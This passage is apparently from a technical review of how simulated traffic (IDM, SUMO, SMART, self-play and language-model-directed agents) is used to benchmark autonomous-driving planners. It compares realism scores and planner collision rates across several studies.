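This is the geometric mean of the shares. Suppose the real B drove fast for half of the eight seconds and slowly for the other half. If 40% of the simulated speeds fall in the fast band and 10% in the slow band, the score is √(0.4 × 0.1), or 0.2. An exact copy of the recording would have half of its speeds in each band and score 0.5, so even recorded traffic has a total score well below 1.

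The histogram ignores when each speed occurred. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulated driver could brake a little earlier or later than the real one without losing points. That is reasonable for traffic in general, but less so for a merge, where timing matters.

The total is a weighted average of the nine scores. Collisions and leaving the road counted double in 2023, and they now contribute half of the total, according to Cornelisse in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. On the data used there, a random policy scored 0.454 and the highest possible score was 0.820, so the usable range is only about 0.37 wide.

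Scoring simulated drivers by how closely they match the recording can also penalize good driving. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which measurement noise made the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. In that scene, a safer simulated driver scored lower than one that left the road more often. Scores from different years are also not directly comparable, because the 2025 version added traffic-light violations to the scoring, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page.

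The most important limitation for planner testing is that the competitors simulate every vehicle in the scene, including the Waymo car. A high score shows that the vehicles behave realistically with each other, but not how B would react to an unfamiliar planner that hesitates on the slip road. Montali and colleagues suggest adding planners that the competitors do not control.

### SUMO against learned traffic

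In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (December 2025), Liang applied the 2024 version of the measure to traffic built on hand-written rules. The SUMO vehicles set their speed with Krauss's safe-speed model rather than the IDM, and changed lanes with SL2015, a SUMO model in which cars move sideways gradually, rather than MOBIL. The results therefore give some evidence about function-based models as a group, but only indirect evidence about the IDM.

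Liang wrote a program that converts Waymo's maps into SUMO road networks and draws many of each driver's parameters at random, including the standstill gap, acceleration and reaction time. The table compares SUMO with two learned models over eight seconds and over a minute.

| | SMART | TrafficBots | SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total realism | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.653 |
| Motion | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
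| Interaction | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Map-keeping | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Collision rate over 60 seconds | 0.35% | 25.07% | 0.47% |
| Off-road rate over 60 seconds | 2.06% | 15.26% | 0.73% |

Liang points out that SUMO reached 87% of SMART's score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, compared with SMART's 8 million. The figure is roughly 70% when the baseline is a random policy's score instead of zero. SUMO still did slightly better than TrafficBots in interaction, which is surprising for such a simple model.

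The long runs only partly support Liang's claim that SUMO is more stable than learned traffic. TrafficBots clearly broke down, but SMART collided slightly less often than SUMO and was worse only at staying on the road. SUMO has an advantage in the off-road test because its vehicles follow a network of lanes. Low collision and off-road rates are also weak evidence of realism, since traffic that never moved would have no collisions.

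SMART's collisions could still spoil a test by producing crashes from which a developer would learn little about the planner. In one of Liang's examples, traffic waited sensibly at a junction for most of a minute, then several cars turned left across oncoming traffic without yielding, which caused multiple collisions within a few seconds.

Liang argues for rule-based traffic because it needs no training, works on a new map once the map is converted, and lets a tester change a driving style by changing a parameter. But Liang had to add rules to keep some stationary cars in place. Without them, SUMO would drive a car that had stopped slightly past the line at a red light straight into the junction, and cars parked at the roadside would set off as soon as the simulation began. SUMO also cannot reproduce drivers who swerve around obstacles, make three-point turns, or inch forward in a queue to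 show that they want to move.

### A thousand interactive scenes

In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues combined the realism measure with a planner test. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, uses two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings. They drew one set at random and chose the other, the interactive set, with the score

S = λ · Σ wᵢ · min(cᵢ/τᵢ, 1)

Each c measures one feature of the recording, τ is the value at which that feature gets its full score, and w is its weight. The number of vehicles whose paths cross the ego vehicle's has the largest weight, 0.30, and gets its full score at four vehicles. The time spent less than three seconds from a collision has a weight of 0.20. Braking, accelerating and steering close to other vehicles account for another 0.30. The number of nearby road users and the distance to the goal have weights of 0.10 each. The factor λ is 1 if reaching the goal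 requires a turn or a lane change, and 0.5 otherwise.

Unlike the selection of Test14-hard, this method does not depend on any planner's results, but it still puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage because it favors turns and lane changes.

The scoring is also stricter than nuPlan's. A planner gets zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. A planner that stays on the slip road therefore gets zero, whereas in nuPlan it can still get most of the points. If a planner succeeds, its score depends on how well it was aligned with its lane (50%), how close it stayed to the centre (30%) and how comfortable the ride was (20%).

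Distelzweig and colleagues ran every planner in eight kinds of traffic. The first three were IDM vehicles, SMART vehicles and replayed recordings. The fourth came from self-play, in which one network learns by trial and error while controlling every vehicle in a scene. Its reward depended only on reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The other four came from a single network with adjustable reward weights, set to drive aggressively, normally, cautiously or as a mixture of the three. The cautious driver loses points above 10 m/s or when a collision is less than 8 seconds away, while the aggressive driver's limits are 45 m/s and 1 second.

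### Which traffic is hardest?

The table gives the planners' scores on the interactive scenes. The hybrid planner uses PDM-Closed unless all its proposals score zero, in which case it uses the self-play network.

| Traffic | IDM planner | PDM-Closed | SMART as planner | Self-play planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15.1 | 24.1 | 28.1 | 45.1 | 57.1 |
| SMART | 15.7 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 47.2 | 62.9 |
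| Self-play | 20.6 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| Replay | 12.2 | 20.7 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.4 |
| Aggressive | 11.2 | 20.8 | 23.7 | 46.5 | 53.2 |
| Normal | 8.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Cautious | 5.4 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 40.1 | 39.1 |
| Mixture | 7.8 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 42.6 | 44.9 |

For every planner, IDM traffic is only the third or fourth easiest of the eight kinds of traffic. It should be among the easiest if it generally made planners look better than they are, as Hagedorn and colleagues concluded from nuPlan. PDM-Closed scored 24.1 in IDM traffic and 30.4 in SMART traffic, almost entirely because it reached its goal 24.8% of the time in IDM traffic and 31.2% in SMART traffic. It also caused slightly fewer collisions in SMART traffic.

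The other four planners also scored higher in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, although the IDM planner's gain was negligible. On the randomly chosen scenes, all five scored lower in SMART traffic, PDM-Closed by about 3 points. This resembles the nuPlan results, where SMART traffic raised scores in lane changes and lowered them in queues. IDM traffic therefore seems fairly easy to drive behind but harder to cross or merge with.

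The IDM settings may also have limited PDM-Closed's progress. The simulated drivers accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², so a leader that starts from a standstill covers at most 32 metres in eight seconds. A planner that cannot change lanes has to stay behind it, even if the human driver in the recording got much further. A tester could check this by raising the IDM's maximum acceleration.

Cautious traffic was the hardest for four of the five planners, and aggressive traffic was easier than normal traffic for all of them. Cautious drivers yield for a long time and block the way, so a planner that only waits makes no progress. Waiting does not fully explain the low scores, because PDM-Closed also caused collisions in 6.9% of the scenes with cautious drivers, compared with 1.7% in IDM traffic.

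The ranking of the planners hardly changes from row to row. SMART narrowly beat the self-play planner under replay, and the self-play planner narrowly beat the hybrid in cautious traffic, but both differences could be due to chance. The choice of traffic affected the ranking more on the random scenes. There, PDM-Closed beat the self-play planner when the other vehicles were controlled by IDM, SMART or self-play, or were replayed, but lost to it in the four kinds of traffic from the adjustable network.

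### How realistic the traffic was

Distelzweig and colleagues also used the 2024 version of Waymo's measure to score the traffic on the interactive scenes. "Average error" is the mean distance from the recorded positions.

| Traffic | Total | Motion | Interaction | Map-keeping | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0 m |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 3.7 m |
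| Normal | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 6.0 m |
| Aggressive | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 5.4 m |
| Cautious | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 14.1 m |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 7.4 m |
| Self-play | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 6.5 m |
| Random | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 34.0 m |

The IDM gets half the recordings' score in motion, its weakest category, and almost 90% in interaction and map-keeping. Distelzweig and colleagues say the motion score is low because the IDM can only follow a leader along a lane.

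The IDM's lack of randomness probably lowers its score too. Its average error over the 32 runs equals the error of its best run, which suggests that all 32 were identical. If so, the histogram contains only one version of each vehicle's drive, and any recorded speed outside it counts as very unlikely. Montali and colleagues found that a learned model scored 11% higher with 32 varied runs than with 32 identical ones. Drawing a different time gap and desired speed for each run might therefore raise the IDM's score without making any single drive more like a human's.

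The score depends heavily on avoiding accidents. The cautious drivers scored slightly higher than the IDM because they seldom collided or left the road, even though they were on average 14 metres from where the real vehicles had been, almost twice as far as the IDM vehicles, and their speeds hardly ever matched the recording. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 in the total score is therefore no reason to prefer one kind of traffic for testing a merge.

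### Self-play planners among IDM vehicles

The self-play planner did best in traffic driven by copies of itself. The next table gives the share of interactive scenes in which each planner caused a collision.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 21.2% |
| SMART | 3.5% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| PDM-Closed | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
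| IDM planner | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

The self-play planner caused eight times as many collisions with IDM vehicles as with copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had adapted too closely to its training partners. During training, the same network controls every vehicle, so the planner can learn to rely on behavior that no other driver shares. For example, it might learn to push into a gap because its copies always slow down there, whereas an IDM vehicle would not.

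More training did not steadily reduce the planner's collisions with IDM vehicles. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the planner saved during a training run of 100 billion steps, counting each action by one vehicle as a step. The planner's collisions with copies of itself stayed near zero throughout, while its collisions with IDM vehicles stayed about ten times as frequent. A more detailed reward, which also covered comfort and lane-keeping, widened this gap.

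Adaptation to training partners is probably only part of the explanation. SMART learned from recordings and never trained with the self-play vehicles, but as a planner it also caused four times as many collisions in IDM traffic as in self-play traffic. The self-play vehicles may be better at avoiding any other vehicle. IDM vehicles respond only to traffic in their own lane, and in BehaviorBench they have no traffic lights or stop signs to obey, so they may enter junctions where a real driver would wait.

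Self-play does not always produce this weakness. GIGAFLOW also learned by self-play, and it did well in nuPlan's IDM traffic. Its training varied the reward weights, which exposed it to many driving styles. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, the training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres.

### The IDM as one opponent among several

These results are a good reason to keep IDM vehicles in a test, though not as the only traffic. SMART caused collisions in 4.3% of scenes when driving among its own copies, and a test with only that traffic would have missed the much higher rate with IDM vehicles. The self-play planner's weakness would also have appeared in SMART traffic. A test should include drivers the planner did not train with, so IDM traffic is more informative for a self-play planner than for one like CaRL, which trained with IDM vehicles.

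An average score across all eight kinds of traffic would be a poor summary because four of them come from the same network. A developer learns more from the separate scores, particularly the lowest.

IDM vehicles are also easier to specify, so a tester who needs B to follow at exactly two seconds, and then at 1.5, has little reason to use a neural network. Geller and colleagues built a simulated driver around a modified IDM and packaged it to run in three simulators. They use it in 13 short scenarios with pass or fail criteria, such as a minimum time gap. The original IDM adds a standstill gap on top of the gap set by T, so they correct T for it. In their test, the simulated driver settled at the specified time gap of two seconds.

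Learned drivers offer less control, even when their designers provide settings to adjust them. Distelzweig and colleagues changed one reward weight of their normal driver at a time. When they halved the speed above which the driver loses points, from 20 to 10 m/s, its average speed fell by 2.2 m/s as intended, but uncomfortable manoeuvres rose from 0.6 to 4.8 per run. Cutting the weight for lane alignment to about a fiftieth of its original value had practically no effect on alignment. In one scene, a cautious driver waiting at a junction reversed to make room for an aggressive one.

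When SMART controlled the ego vehicle in the interactive scenes, it left the road in 3 to 7% of them, depending on the traffic, compared with 1 to 2% for the IDM planner. This is probably because small errors build up, which is also why a model that looks realistic for eight seconds may not stay realistic for a minute.

*ECoSim* (2026) tries to make learned traffic easier to direct. A tester can guide a vehicle with a sketch, a text instruction or a numerical code for a type of behaviour. To measure how well the vehicles follow this guidance, the researchers took the guidance from what the recorded vehicles went on to do, so high realism in that test is less impressive than it would be without such hints. For unusual scenarios, they transferred the guidance from other vehicles in similar situations, which is closer to what a tester would do.

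### Traffic directed by a language model

*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) used a language model to direct people and vehicles in nuPlan scenes. Its benchmark, SemanticPlan, has more than 230 scenes of over 50 types, such as a child running after a ball or two drivers standing in the road talking after a minor crash. Each directed person or driver has a written role. Every two seconds, the language model receives that role, a description of the surroundings and the result of the last action, then selects the next action.

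For vehicles, it chooses from a list of commands, such as changing lanes, moving sideways within the lane, slowing to a given speed, parking, reversing or honking. The simulator plans a path for the command, and the IDM still controls the speed along that path.

This division of work was much safer than letting the language model drive. With the list of commands, the vehicles scored 0.91 out of 1 for avoiding collisions and 0.96 for staying on the drivable area. When the language model controlled the vehicles' movements directly, the scores were 0.51 and 0.70, and when it drew their paths, they were 0.29 and 0.44.

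In the merge, a tester could write that B's driver likes to let people in. The language model could then make B slow down while the ego vehicle is still on the slip road. No setting of the IDM or MOBIL can do this. But at 25 m/s, B travels 50 metres between decisions. If the ego vehicle moved over sooner than expected, the IDM would again determine how hard B braked.

Gu and colleagues tested eight planners in scenes where the main danger is a collision. Their score multiplies progress by safety, which is zero if the planner causes a collision.

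| Planner | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| PDM-Closed | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| PLUTO | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| IDM planner | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| PlanTF | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Diffusion Planner | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| GC-PGP | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| UrbanDriver | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The planners that check their proposals against rules did best, and the plain IDM planner beat four learned ones. The language model did not react to any of the planners because Gu and colleagues, to save time, generated three versions of each scene in advance and replayed the movements it had directed for every planner. Ordinary vehicles followed the IDM. Some of the collisions may therefore be the phantom collisions seen in log replay.

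In a second set of scenes, the language model keeps running during the test. The planner has to follow a police officer's signals, keep out of certain areas or decide whether to honk. Gu and colleagues added a language model to the IDM planner to make these decisions, and the planner's score rose from 0.35 to 0.39. When they also let the added model order a stop, the planner entered the forbidden areas much less often but made so little progress that its score fell to 0.31.

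The directed road users completed the intended behaviour in 89% of runs, or 65% with a smaller language model, in ten types of scene where a program could check the outcome. Pedestrians averaged 2.0 m/s, twice as fast as in nuPlan's recordings, although some were supposed to be running. One evaluation of the IDM planner with the language model running took 15.1 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 1.5 hours for the replayed set.
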